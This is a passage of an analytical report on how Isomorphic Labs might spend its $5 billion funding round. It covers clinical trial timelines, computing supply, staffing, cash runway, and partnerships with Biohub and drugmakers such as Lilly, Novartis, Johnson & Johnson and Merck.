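These times leave the end-2026 target barely possible. If the FDA had received an application on 17 November, the day of the funding announcement, the 30 days would have ended on 17 December, leaving two weeks to enrol and dose a patient over the holidays. For an application received after 1 December, the 30 days would end in 2027. A British trial that took the average 122 days from 17 November would be ready around 19 March 2027. Isomorphic could also start elsewhere, such as in Australia, where a company can begin many early trials once it has an ethics committee's approval and has notified the regulator.

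The company's statements are consistent with a first human dose in the first half of 2027, though this is an inference. Hassabis described preclinical work in May. If that work was formal toxicology on a chosen candidate, began around the end of 2025 and takes a year to eighteen months, it would end between December 2026 and mid-2027. If he meant earlier laboratory work, the first dose could be later.

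AI can do little about most of these delays. Isomorphic Labs told the inquiry that the industry takes six years on average to find a target and a potential drug for it, and that AI can cut this to months. Any such saving would come before the candidate enters formal toxicology, and designing the molecule with AI doesn't shorten a four-week animal study. The engine could help indirectly by producing candidates that fail these studies less often or are easier to manufacture, but Isomorphic has published no results on either.

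### What "AI-first" clinical infrastructure could cover

Isomorphic said in its November release that the proceeds would support its "scalable AI-first translational and clinical development infrastructure". It did not describe that infrastructure, which could consist mostly of people, software, patient data or hospital contracts. Each would imply a different level of spending.

Isomorphic Labs' evidence to the parliamentary inquiry is the best guide to what the company wants, although it was asking for changes in government policy and not setting out its own budget. Much of the evidence concerns biomarkers, measurable signs in the body that can identify suitable patients or show whether a drug is working. The company wrote that trials of precision medicines will need omics data (large sets of measurements of patients' genes, proteins and tissues) to recruit the right patients, divide them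 into groups and follow their progress. It wants better links between the health service's genetic records, research data and commercial trial centres.

Whether a trial detects a drug's benefit can depend on which patients it enrols. For example, a cancer drug might shrink tumours in half of the patients with a certain mutation but in only one in twenty of the others. If one patient in ten has the mutation, a trial of 40 unselected patients would produce about four responses, and the company might drop the drug. A trial of 40 patients with the mutation would produce about 20. A model that correctly predicted which mutation mattered would therefore be far more valuable than one that only sped up the paperwork.

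Isomorphic already has some of the data for such models. It told the inquiry that it uses UK Biobank, a study of the health and genes of about half a million volunteers, along with patient cohorts and datasets that it licenses. It also cited research which found that drugs were more than 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence supported their targets. That is a good reason to use genetic data when choosing targets, but it does not show that Isomorphic's models use the data well.

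The company was more cautious about toxicology. It wrote that data from newer laboratory methods "could one day lead to" computer predictions of toxicity at the earliest stages of drug discovery. This implies that software will not soon replace the safety studies its first candidates need. The company also asked for clear guidance on how regulators will treat computed evidence, such as predictions of toxicity or binding, in a submission. This suggests that Isomorphic expects to submit such evidence with its laboratory results and does not know how much weight the MHRA will give it. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have jointly published general principles for using AI in drug development, which the company cited as an example for Britain.

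Anything beyond these statements is inference. An AI-first clinical group might predict how long a drug will stay in the blood at each dose, simulate several trial designs before choosing one, or look for hospitals with enough eligible patients. It could also feed each trial's results back into the models to help with the next candidate. All of these would fit the word "scalable", since a team could reuse the software for each new drug. But Isomorphic would still need physicians to judge side effects, specialists to deal with regulators and staff to check the records at each hospital.

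Wolf, whom Isomorphic Labs still listed as chief medical officer on its website in August 2026, is in charge of that work. He trained in medical oncology and has worked in the industry for nearly 20 years. He came from Relay Therapeutics, which also uses computer simulation to design drugs. He held the same post there and took several molecules into pivotal trials, which are meant to support an application for approval. At Blueprint Medicines he led programmes that brought two drugs, Ayvakit and Gavreto, to approval. Gavreto treats patients whose tumours carry changes in a gene called RET, so Wolf has direct experience of trials that select patients by mutation.

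In an interview that Isomorphic Labs (2025) published with the appointment, Wolf said he wanted people with experience in all aspects of clinical development. The office is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a good place to find them because many drug companies and teaching hospitals are nearby. He mentioned earlier trials of his that involved Massachusetts General Hospital, Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, but did not say that any of them had agreed to test Isomorphic's drugs. In its May release, eleven months later, the company again listed clinical staff among the people it wanted to hire.

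The size of the clinical operation Isomorphic needs depends on how far it develops its drugs itself. In 2025 Fortune reported that the company aimed to license out its own candidates after early-stage trials. A larger drugmaker would then usually run and pay for Phase 3, so Isomorphic would need a clinical group big enough only for the early stages. The November release mentions neither licensing nor late-stage trials. If Isomorphic now plans to take its drugs to approval itself, it will need a much larger organisation and could spend more of the $5 billion on clinical work.

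## What has the company said about computing power, staff and offices?

Isomorphic Labs said very little about computing power, staff or offices in November. In its release, it did not define "global infrastructure" or give a computing budget or hiring target.

The infrastructure probably includes computing power, because Isomorphic had raised money for that twice before. NBC Philadelphia reported in April 2025 that the company planned to spend part of its first outside round on more computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that it planned to use the May round to scale computing, generate more data and build out programmes. Generating data usually takes laboratory experiments, so the infrastructure might also include laboratories, either Isomorphic's own or a contractor's. It probably doesn't include large data centres, because the biggest cost tens of billions of dollars each and Alphabet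 already runs a worldwide network of them.

### Computing supply and the Nvidia remark

Hassabis told Bloomberg on the day of the announcement that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines", Dina reported. He most likely meant that the company can count on getting enough computing power, because some AI companies were worried at the time about Nvidia, the dominant maker of chips for training and running AI models.

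Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive five days earlier, on 12 November, after press reports about his private life. The finance professor Chester Spatt expected chip buyers to become "much more reluctant to concentrate their purchases with a single source", as quoted in Ortutay and Huamani (2026), *Fallout from the Nvidia scandal may dampen the exuberance*. In March, Huang had predicted that Nvidia's backlog of unfilled orders would reach $1 trillion by the end of the year.

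Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia did not stop chip production, and part of the worry was about money. Franzen (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns*, asked how much of America's AI expansion depended on investors' faith in Huang as a dealmaker. Nvidia has also invested heavily in other AI companies. A company that relied on Nvidia for both chips and capital had more reason to worry than Isomorphic, which had just raised $5 billion and does not list Nvidia among its investors.

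The alarm over Huang seems to have passed quickly. Within weeks, The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* (2026) referred to a "Jensen-reinstatement rally" in Nvidia's shares that had already reversed. The worry in its headline was a chip glut, which would make computing cheaper for companies like Isomorphic.

Isomorphic's main protection is its parent, Alphabet. In an early interview, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis unveils his vision for Isomorphic*, Hassabis told Dunn that the company benefits from belonging to Alphabet mostly through "the vast amounts of compute we need". Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and its cloud business rents out TPUs and Nvidia chips.

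Isomorphic has not said in its public statements about the round which chips it uses, how many, or what it pays for them. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on TPUs, but the AlphaFold 3 code that it later released to researchers runs on Nvidia chips. Isomorphic helped develop AlphaFold 3, so it may well use both kinds.

Access to Google's chips makes Hassabis's claim plausible, but some risks remain. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the most advanced chips for Google and Nvidia, so a disruption there would affect both. Isomorphic also has to share Google's supply with DeepMind and Google Cloud's other customers. And if Isomorphic pays Google for computing, some of the money that outside investors put into the Series C will go to Alphabet.

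The British government has offered a second source of computing power. Sovereign AI (2026), the state fund that invested in the company, said its support would include access to the UK's largest AI supercomputers, but did not say how much time on them Isomorphic would get. That access might not reduce any dependence on Nvidia, because one of them, Isambard-AI in Bristol, runs on Nvidia chips.

### Why drug design takes so much computing

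Isomorphic needs computing power first to train its models and then to run them on possible drugs. During training, a model predicts a structure that scientists have already determined, and software measures the error and slightly adjusts millions of numbers inside the model. The software repeats this process millions of times.

Each prediction is a large calculation. AlphaFold 3 records how every pair of amino acids in a protein relates, and refines each pair by checking it against each of the other amino acids. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about a million pairs and a billion triplets, and the model works through them dozens of times. A protein twice as long has eight times as many triplets. Isomorphic hasn't revealed whether IsoDDE works this way.

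The final training run may be a small part of the total computing used to develop a model. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 TPU cores, which is modest by current standards, but researchers normally train many experimental versions before they settle on one.

Running the finished models can take more computing power than training them, depending on how widely chemists search. They can't test all 10^60 possible molecules, because even at a billion a second that would take about 10^51 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Isomorphic Labs' *An engine built for the scale of the problem* explains that the company's engine therefore searches selectively.

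Such a search can still be expensive. Suppose one prediction takes a minute on one chip, and the chip costs $3 an hour to rent. Both figures are assumptions, since Isomorphic has published neither. Predicting the shapes of 20,000 designs once each would take 333 chip-hours and cost about $1,000. But Isomorphic got its best antibody results by making 1,000 attempts at each structure. Doing that for all 20,000 designs would cost about $1 million and keep 1,000 chips busy for two weeks. At that rate, ten rounds of design on each of 20 programmes would cost about $200 million.

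Chemists would probably make repeated attempts only for a shortlist, which would cost far less. The company can therefore choose how much to spend on searching. More money would let it search more widely or make more attempts at each structure, which might or might not produce better drugs.

### Staff and offices

Isomorphic Labs said in May that the Series B would support its "existing hiring targets" in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work. It did not say what the targets were, and it did not mention them in November. The clinical organisation it says it is building will need people, so the omission doesn't mean it has stopped hiring. In July 2025 Colin Murdoch, then the company's president, told Fortune, "We're staffing up now," when discussing human trials.

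The latest reliable headcount is from 2024, when the British company had 125 employees, up from 71 in 2023 and 43 in 2022, according to Endole. Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs’ $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials*, a brief item on an investment website, gives a figure of "350+" across all sites in May 2026. That is plausible for a company that has raised so much money, but it is much weaker evidence than filed accounts. Comparing the two figures could also exaggerate the growth, because the accounts cover one British company and the later number includes the American and Swiss offices.

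Isomorphic hired some of its early staff from two rival British AI drug companies, BenevolentAI and Exscientia, which had both made large cuts. Sifted's *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs poaches talent from embattled AI rivals* (2025) cited workforce data showing that Isomorphic had hired 12 researchers and engineers from BenevolentAI and seven from Exscientia since the start of 2023. Those 19 people would have been about 15% of a company with 125 employees.

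Isomorphic has its headquarters in London, an office in Massachusetts where it is building its clinical group, and an office in Lausanne, Switzerland. It listed the same three sites in its May and November releases and announced no new ones with the Series C. Lausanne is a good place to recruit machine-learning researchers because it has a large technical university, EPFL, but the company did not describe the office's work in either release.

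Job advertisements give only a partial view of the current mix of staff. The computational drug design roles that Isomorphic was advertising in November combine computer modelling with chemistry, so they are hard to classify as either AI or laboratory work. They do not show how many laboratory or clinical staff the company wants. The May hiring statement did not list laboratory scientists as a separate group, although "drug design" could include chemists who work at a bench. In a May 2026 advertisement, Isomorphic Labs asked for three days a week in the office. If it keeps that rule, most new staff will have to live near one of the three sites, and rapid hiring will require more office space.

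Sovereign AI also offered help with visas, which could make it easier to bring specialists to London, but not to the other two offices.

### How long $5 billion could last

Sifted's *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024) reported the most detailed spending figures, which come from the British company's accounts for 2023. Research and development cost £49 million that year, up from £12 million in 2022. Staff costs rose from £7 million to £20 million, or about £280,000 per employee. The loss after tax rose from £17 million to £60 million, and the company reported no revenue.

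The 2024 loss was probably about £72 million. Endole's summary of the accounts does not give the loss, but it shows net assets (what the company owns minus what it owes) rising from £12.1 million to £122.6 million during the year. Sifted reported that the company received £182 million in August 2024 from its holding company, a US business owned by Alphabet. Without a loss, that money would have raised net assets to about £194 million, which is about £72 million more than the actual figure. The estimate would be wrong if the company issued other shares that year or if accounting adjustments changed its net assets.

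The 2025 accounts were due by 30 September 2026 and should show higher spending, but the press does not seem to have covered them.

In May, UKTN (2026) converted the $2.1 billion round to £1.6 billion. At that rate, $5 billion is about £3.8 billion. The table shows how long that would last at the estimated 2024 loss and at multiples of it. It leaves out interest, future income from partners and any money left from the earlier rounds.

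| Annual loss (illustration) | Years that $5 billion would last |
|---|---|
| £72 million, the 2024 estimate | 53 |
| £360 million, five times as much | 11 |
| £720 million, ten times as much | 5 |
| £1.44 billion, twenty times as much | 2.6 |

The first row is certainly too low for 2026. If Isomorphic now has 350 employees at the 2023 cost per head, staff alone cost about £98 million a year. If its annual loss has grown in line with headcount, the loss is now between £200 million and £300 million a year, and $5 billion would last 13 to 19 years. Investors rarely give a company that much time, so Isomorphic presumably told them it would spend much faster.

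The British accounts may also leave out some of the group's costs, such as those of staff employed by companies in other countries. Endole's record of filings shows that the British company issued new shares in March and August 2025, which suggests that its parent supplies money in instalments. The group could therefore probably draw on more than the £26 million that the British company had in the bank at the end of 2024. The loss may also understate spending. Lilly and Novartis paid Isomorphic more than $80 million in 2024, and any part of that counted as income would have reduced the loss.

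Past spending will be an even poorer guide once trials begin. In 2023 and 2024 Isomorphic was designing molecules and testing them in the laboratory, so its figures for those years don't include the expense of treating patients. A Phase 1 trial with a few dozen people may cost several million dollars, which the company could easily afford. A Phase 3 cancer trial with 1,000 patients, at an assumed $100,000 each, would cost $100 million. That is slightly more than the company's estimated loss for 2024, and a drug may need more than one such trial.

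Trials are also harder to cut back than computing. Isomorphic could rent fewer chips next year if money ran short, but if it stopped a trial halfway, it would lose much of what it had spent and might not learn whether the drug worked. BenevolentAI, which had raised more than $300 million before it went public, had a drug fail in a clinical trial in 2023. It then dropped other programmes and laid off staff in several rounds.

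## Which partnerships are part of the plan?

Isomorphic has two kinds of partnership. It says it is creating a "partner ecosystem" to learn how diseases work, which will probably cost it money. Large pharmaceutical companies also pay it to design drugs for them. The Series C is meant to help with both.

### Why a design engine needs to know about disease

IsoDDE can design a molecule for a protein, but someone still has to choose which protein to target, and the right choice can differ even between two cancers with the same mutation.

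The cancer drug vemurafenib, for example, blocks a mutated form of BRAF, a protein that signals cells to divide. In trials it shrank tumours in about half of melanoma patients with the mutation, but in only about one in twenty bowel cancer patients with the same mutation. When the drug blocks BRAF in bowel cancer cells, another protein, EGFR, becomes more active and restarts the growth signal. Melanoma cells usually have little EGFR. Doctors now give bowel cancer patients with the mutation a BRAF drug together with an antibody against EGFR. A model of how molecules fit into BRAF could not have predicted the difference between the two cancers, because the drug fits the protein equally well in both.

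A biology model might learn about such detours from experiments in which researchers switch off a gene or add a drug, then measure which other genes become more or less active. The number of possible experiments is enormous because human cells have about 20,000 genes that carry instructions for proteins. Switching off each gene in 400 cell types and measuring 100 cells each time would take 800 million cells. Researchers could also look for a detour like the one through EGFR by switching off pairs of genes. Testing every possible pair would take about 20 billion cells for a single cell type.

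Isomorphic Labs named no members of the ecosystem in the November release. Its partnerships page, *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, names four partners, all drugmakers. It also mentions biotechs and contract research organisations, which run experiments for a fee, as possible partners.

### Biohub's Virtual Biology Initiative

The closest public match for the ecosystem is the Virtual Biology Initiative, which Isomorphic joined on 7 October 2026, six weeks before it announced the round. Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, runs the initiative to produce open data for training AI models of cells. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) puts the total commitment at $1.8 billion. The initiative aims to measure how cells respond to interventions, such as drugs, across far more cell types and conditions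 than anyone has studied.

The $1.8 billion is not all new money. It appears to consist of $500 million that Biohub pledged in April, more than $500 million from the US Department of Energy over five years, $300 million from Google DeepMind, Isomorphic and Meta together, and datasets that the National Institutes of Health built with more than $500 million of earlier federal funding. Those datasets account for more than a quarter of the total.

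Biohub did not say how much of the $300 million Isomorphic would pay. If the three companies split it equally, Isomorphic would pay $100 million, or 2% of the Series C. Even the full $300 million would be 6%. Isomorphic made the commitment before it announced the Series C, so it may pay some or all of its share from money raised in earlier rounds.

Much of the work is on new ways to measure cells. Biohub is putting $400 million of its own money into tools such as cryo-electron tomography, which shows the inside of frozen cells in near-atomic detail, and microscopes that can image millions to billions of cells in living tissue. Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, said in KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push* that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells, but an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. He expects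 the first dataset in about a year and accurate predictive models within five.

The five-year forecast is optimistic and comes from someone raising money for the project. Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology* (2026) described the April launch as a bet that more data and computing will make the models more useful, but nobody yet knows how much data is enough.

In Biohub's announcement, Jaderberg said Isomorphic joined because generating the data "requires scaling past the limits of what any single organization can produce today". Isomorphic also gets early access, because companies that help pay for the data can use it exclusively for one year before Biohub publishes it, according to *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026). If the first dataset is ready in October 2027, Isomorphic's rivals might have to wait until October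 2028 to use it.

Isomorphic will share its head start with Meta and Google DeepMind, and perhaps with drugmakers, which Biohub plans to approach for money next. Rives also told Reuters, in a story carried by KSL, that data from the government-funded work will have no such restrictions. The project could therefore improve Isomorphic's biology models without putting them far ahead of anyone else's.

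It is also unclear whether Isomorphic meant this project when it wrote about an ecosystem. The project's purpose fits, and Jaderberg called Isomorphic a "founding member". But Biohub started and coordinates the initiative, while Isomorphic said it was creating its own ecosystem and did not mention Biohub in the November release. Isomorphic might have meant deals it has yet to announce, for example with hospitals, whose records show which patients got better on which treatment.

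At least one drugmaker, MSD (known as Merck & Co. in the United States and Canada), already has a deal like that with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. The deal will combine Mayo's clinical and genetic data with computer models of how cells behave, called "virtual cells", to understand diseases better and choose drug targets. A similar agreement between Isomorphic and a hospital would fit the release's description better than the Biohub project does.

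### How the drugmakers pay

Isomorphic's drug-discovery partnerships are much better documented. The company announced its first, with Eli Lilly, on 7 January 2024 (Isomorphic Labs, 2024) and another with Novartis the same day (Isomorphic Labs, 2024). It expanded the Novartis deal thirteen months later (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). It added Johnson & Johnson in January 2026 (Isomorphic Labs, 2026) and Merck in November.

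| Partner and date | Work | Upfront payment | Maximum milestones | Royalties on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, 7 January 2024 | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits (%) |
| Novartis, 7 January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million, plus some research costs | $1.2 billion | Mid-single to low double digits (%) |
| Novartis, 18 February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | "Same financial terms", no figure | "Same financial terms", no figure | "Same financial terms" |
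| Johnson & Johnson, 20 January 2026 | Several targets and types of drug | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Merck, 19 November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Amount not disclosed | Amount not disclosed | Tiered, rates not disclosed |

Only the upfront payment is certain. The partner makes a milestone payment when a programme reaches an agreed step, such as the choice of a candidate, the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of annual sales. If the programme stops, the payments stop too. Royalties begin only when the drug is on sale, and "tiered" means that the percentage rises with sales.

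Isomorphic Labs (2024) wrote, accurately, that the Lilly and Novartis deals had "the potential to be worth nearly $3 billion" before royalties. pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt* says the two drugmakers have "pledged" almost that amount, but they have promised to pay it in full only if every programme succeeds at every step, which almost never happens.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how far the likely income can be below the maximum. The $1.2 billion in the first Novartis deal comes to $400 million per target. Suppose Novartis owes $20 million of that by the start of Phase 1 (which has a 50% chance of being reached), $40 million at the start of Phase 3 (15%), $140 million on approval (5%) and $200 million if the drug sells very well (2%). On average, Isomorphic would then receive $10 million, $6 million, $7 million and $4 million from these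 payments, or $27 million per target. That is about 7% of the maximum, and much of it would arrive years from now.

The Johnson & Johnson deal is the only one Isomorphic has described as including biologics. Isomorphic makes the computer predictions and designs, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes the programmes forward. Isomorphic said its engine can handle small molecules, antibodies, peptides (short chains of amino acids) and molecular glues, which are small molecules that make two proteins stick together. It did not say which of these the partners would work on first. The arrangement is useful to Isomorphic, which wants to work in "pretty much all modalities", because Johnson & Johnson will pay for at least some of the experiments that test the engine on unfamiliar types of drug.

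### Upfront payments and the $5 billion

The two disclosed upfront payments from partners total $82.5 million, which is 1.65% of the Series C and slightly less than the company's estimated loss for 2024.

The real total is higher, though probably not by enough to matter. If Novartis paid the same amount per target for three more programmes, it added $37.5 million. If Johnson & Johnson and Merck each paid as much as Lilly, they added $90 million. These payments would bring the total to $210 million, or about 4% of the $5 billion. Isomorphic therefore depends almost entirely on investors, and probably will until a drug of its own or a partner's gets through late trials. This is normal for a young drug company, but few have raised so much before testing a drug in people.

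But upfront payments understate what partners contribute. A drugmaker that takes over a programme also pays for toxicology, manufacturing and trials, which could eventually cost hundreds of millions of dollars for one drug. In exchange, Isomorphic gives up most of the profit. It contributes staff time and computing power for the design, so partnered programmes should use much less of the $5 billion than drugs it develops alone, unless it chooses to share the partner's costs.

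### Merck and the option to share costs

Merck and Isomorphic announced their collaboration on 19 November, two days after the funding round. They will look for small molecules that act on one cancer target, which they described only as of "strategic importance", according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic will supply molecular designs, and Merck will supply data for the engine and be responsible for preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales.

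Merck needs new cancer drugs because the patents on its immunotherapy Keytruda will expire. Keytruda brought in about $25 billion in the first nine months of 2026, Robinson reported. Merck already has more than 15 cancer drug candidates in development, so a collaboration on one more target is a small part of its plans.

The data may be worth as much to Isomorphic as the cash. Merck will provide "selected" proprietary datasets, Robinson wrote, but the companies have not said what is in them. Large drugmakers typically hold unpublished protein structures and measurements of thousands of compounds, including many that failed. The failures are especially useful for training a model because journals mostly report compounds that worked. The companies have not said whether Isomorphic may use models trained on Merck's data for other projects. If it may not, the data will help with this target but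 do little to improve the engine in general.

George Addona, who leads discovery and preclinical development at Merck's research division, told Robinson that success with AI depends on "close coordination of wet-lab and dry-lab functions". Isomorphic runs the dry lab, where the work is done on computers. Merck will presumably do most of the wet-lab work, which involves handling chemicals and cells, so the speed of each design cycle will depend partly on how quickly Merck can make and test the molecules.

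Merck will pay Isomorphic an upfront sum, further sums at research, development, regulatory and commercial milestones, and tiered royalties. Isomorphic also has an option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. It did not mention such an option when it announced the Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson deals, although those contracts might contain one.

Suppose the normal royalty averages 8%, and Isomorphic can raise it to 14% by paying $150 million towards trials. If the drug reaches the market and sells $1 billion a year for ten years, Isomorphic would receive $1.4 billion instead of $800 million. Paying $150 million for a chance at an extra $600 million is worthwhile only if the drug has at least a 25% chance of reaching those sales. In practice the threshold would be higher, because Isomorphic would pay years before it received any royalties.

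Timing would therefore matter a lot. Historically, only about one in twenty cancer drugs that entered Phase 1 won approval, compared with more than two in five of those that entered Phase 3. Paying the full $150 million just before Phase 3 could be a good bet, but paying it before Phase 1 would be a poor one unless Isomorphic had strong reasons to think its drug was better than most. In its account of the terms, Morningstar does not say when Isomorphic has to decide or what share of the costs it would pay.

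A large cash reserve makes the option usable. In this example the company would have to pay $150 million and might wait a decade for the return. A small biotech would normally have to raise new money first, or let the option lapse. For Isomorphic the payment would be 3% of the Series C, which it could afford to lose. The link between the round and the option is an inference, because neither partner has publicly connected them. But deals of this kind usually take months to negotiate, so the two companies probably settled the terms while Isomorphic was still raising the money.

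### What a signed deal proves

In its May release, Isomorphic Labs called its collaborations with drugmakers "a significant validation" of its approach. The deals show that experienced drug researchers thought its engine, IsoDDE, was worth some cash, data and staff time. Their opinion matters more because outsiders cannot test IsoDDE. Drugmakers sometimes test a design company before signing by asking it to predict their unpublished results. If Merck or Johnson & Johnson did this, they know more about the engine than the public does.

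But a drugmaker can sign deals like these without being convinced that the technology works. Lilly spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024, and the $45 million upfront payment is 0.4% of that. It can back several competing technologies at that scale and expect most of them to disappoint. Further payments depend on results, so Lilly owes little more if the molecules fail.

Isomorphic's rival Exscientia had a bigger deal than any of these. In January 2022 the French drugmaker Sanofi agreed to pay it $100 million upfront and up to $5.2 billion in milestones, more than Lilly and Novartis together offered Isomorphic. Less than three years later, after dropping programmes and cutting staff, Exscientia merged into an American competitor, Recursion. The Sanofi deal showed that a large drugmaker was interested in AI design, but not that Exscientia's drugs would work.

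Novartis's decision to add programmes is better evidence than its first signature, because by then its scientists had worked with Isomorphic for a year. Fiona Marshall, its president of biomedical research, said that Novartis had chosen "particularly challenging targets" and had seen the collaboration explore kinds of molecule that traditional methods could not reach. Her account supports the claim that the engine finds unfamiliar starting points. It is much weaker evidence that those starting points will become medicines, since a year is too short to find out, and Marshall was speaking in Isomorphic's own press release. Novartis added the programmes on the original terms, so a year of results did not visibly raise Isomorphic's price, though the first contract may have fixed the price of any additions.

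A stronger sign would be a partner choosing one of Isomorphic's molecules as a candidate. The partner would do so after testing the molecule in its own laboratories, and would then have to spend millions of dollars on toxicology and manufacturing for it. Isomorphic says on its partnerships page that it measures these collaborations by how far they move potential medicines "toward the clinic". Almost three years after the first two deals, the page lists no partnered candidate.

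## How do the November plans differ from those of May 2026?

Isomorphic Labs announced its $2.1 billion Series B, led by Thrive Capital, on 12 May 2026. It said it would use the money to develop and deploy IsoDDE, move its drug programmes towards the clinic and support hiring across its sites. Hassabis said the company had shown its approach was "fundamentally sound" and that the focus was now on "scaling our technology to its full potential".

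In November the company raised more than twice as much as in May and listed more uses for the money. Most of the added uses were work it had already begun or that Hassabis had already talked about. The clearest exceptions were disease biology and the partnerships meant to support it.

The table compares what the company wrote in its May and November releases. It leaves out remarks from interviews.

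| Subject | May 2026, $2.1 billion | November 2026, $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | "Continued development and deployment" of IsoDDE | "Continue to mature" IsoDDE |
| Biology | Not a separate use of the money | Expand "deeper into new biology"; build foundational biology models |
| Pipeline | Speed up and expand programmes "towards the clinic" | Advance and enlarge the in-house and partnered pipeline; take candidates "to clinical trials" |
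| Clinical capacity | Hire clinical staff | "Continued build" of translational and clinical infrastructure |
| Infrastructure | None named, though the company would "scale its business globally" | "Global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering |
| Hiring | Support "existing hiring targets" | No mention |
| Partnerships | Novartis, Lilly and Johnson & Johnson deals, as "significant validation" | A new "partner ecosystem" to study disease; no members named |
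| Evidence offered | February report on IsoDDE, "viable candidates", partnerships, the round itself | "Positive preclinical results", without data |
| Dates | No trial date | No trial date |

Both rounds fund the engine and the pipeline, and the changes in those two rows are mostly in wording. The November plan to take candidates "to clinical trials" may not go further than the May plan to move programmes "towards the clinic", because Hassabis spoke in the November release of driving the first programmes "towards clinical trials".

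### Which of the November plans are new?

The plan for disease biology is the one most likely to be new. In May the company mentioned biology mainly to praise IsoDDE, which it said could "navigate novel biological systems". In November it said it would spend some of the money on new biology models. The ambition is older than that, since Jaderberg was already talking in 2025 about making AI agents fluent in biology, and the word "deeper" suggests that some work had begun. But Isomorphic also joined Biohub's project to collect data on cells between the two rounds, so a change of priorities is more likely than a change of wording.

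The way Isomorphic described its partnerships seems to be part of the same shift. In May it named three drugmakers and cited their deals as evidence that its approach works. In November it named none, and the only partnerships it listed among its plans were future ones for studying disease. The drugmakers' role has not changed, though. Isomorphic still mentioned results from partnered programmes in the November release, and two days later it announced another deal of the same kind with Merck, according to Morningstar.

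The "global infrastructure" is harder to judge because it is undefined. Hassabis had discussed two of its likely parts in May, in an interview with Garfinkle (2026), *Demis Hassabis on his rush to ‘solve all disease’*. One was computing power, which he called "the obvious thing" in the near term, although he said Isomorphic needs less of it than a laboratory trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The other was automated laboratories, where robots run experiments. "I've no doubt that, at some point, we will go out and do that," he said, but he wanted to get the timing right. He thought more research was needed on automation and on which repeatable steps to automate.

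The caution makes sense. Robots are good at repeating a measurement thousands of times, such as how tightly each compound in a batch binds to a protein. Making the compounds is harder to automate, because each new molecule may need its own sequence of chemical reactions. Better models could also make some of those experiments unnecessary after a company has already bought the equipment.

The November infrastructure seems more likely to be mostly computing, which was already planned, than to include automated laboratories. Isomorphic announced no laboratory and did not say that it had settled the questions Hassabis raised in May. If the infrastructure does include automated laboratories, Hassabis decided within six months that the time for them had come, which would be a real change of plan.

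Isomorphic Labs planned to build clinical capacity well before November. It started building its clinical group in June 2025, eleven months before the Series B. The November release described the plan more fully, adding translational work and the label "AI-first". Neither release shows that clinical spending will rise faster than the company expected in May, though it may well do so.

The least important difference is probably that the November release omits the sentence about hiring. Isomorphic Labs called its hiring targets "existing" in the May release, so it had set them before that round, and leaving them out in November does not show that it had abandoned them. The sites were not new in May either. The company had announced its Lausanne office in May 2023, for example.

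Isomorphic also left out of its November release its best-known phrase, "solve all disease", which both Hassabis and Joshua Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital, had used in May to describe the company's mission. Buntz (2026), in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’*, called this language maximalist and contrasted it with that of OpenAI's Sam Altman, who had moderated "cure all diseases" to "cures for diseases". In the November release Hassabis spoke more modestly of "tangible impact for patients". His ambition does not seem to have shrunk, since he told Bloomberg the same day that he wanted to make hundreds of drugs a year.

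Isomorphic did not set an amount for any use, a deadline or a result that outsiders could check, such as a number of drugs in trials by a certain year, in either release, so "commitment" would be too strong a word for either list. Hassabis told Garfinkle in May that the aim was a platform for the whole problem of disease, and that "we don't measure ourselves by one individual program". That is reasonable when most drug candidates fail, but it means that one failed drug would not count against the plan. Isomorphic has not said publicly what would count against it.

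### The evidence offered for each round

In May the company pointed to its February report on IsoDDE, which at least gave outsiders scores to compare with other models' scores. Jaderberg added that the engine was finding viable candidates "with unprecedented speed". The company also described the funding round as "further validation" of its technology. That argument is close to circular, because the investors were betting that the technology works. Their investment shows how confident they were, and perhaps that they had seen private data, but it isn't a separate test of the engine.

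The November release contains no benchmark scores or claim that the round is a validation. Its main evidence is the positive preclinical results. Results from cells and animals are more relevant to patients than predictions of molecular shape, but without the data, outsiders can check less of the November case than of the May one.

The preclinical claim also partly repeated what Hassabis had told Garfinkle in May, that "a bunch" of the programmes were in preclinical work and that it was "going very well".

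Company executives sounded equally sure of the technology in May and November. Jaderberg said in the May release, "Our drug design engine works." By early November he was saying that "our hypothesis has been proven", as Dina reported. Whether that is true depends on what the hypothesis was. Laboratory work can show that AI finds molecules with the right properties faster than chemists do alone, and Isomorphic may have shown this to its own satisfaction, but only human trials can show that those molecules make good medicines.

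### What changed between the rounds

The most measurable change is in the number of programmes. In May, Buntz reported 17 active programmes in cancer, immunology and cardiovascular disease, and in November Hassabis said there were more than 20. If both counted the same things, Isomorphic added at least four in six months. But Buntz gave no source for the figure and did not make clear whether it included projects shared with drugmakers, so some of the increase could reflect a difference in counting.

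The November release did not mention cardiovascular disease. It named only the areas where the company's own programmes had produced good preclinical results, so the heart programmes may be at an earlier stage.

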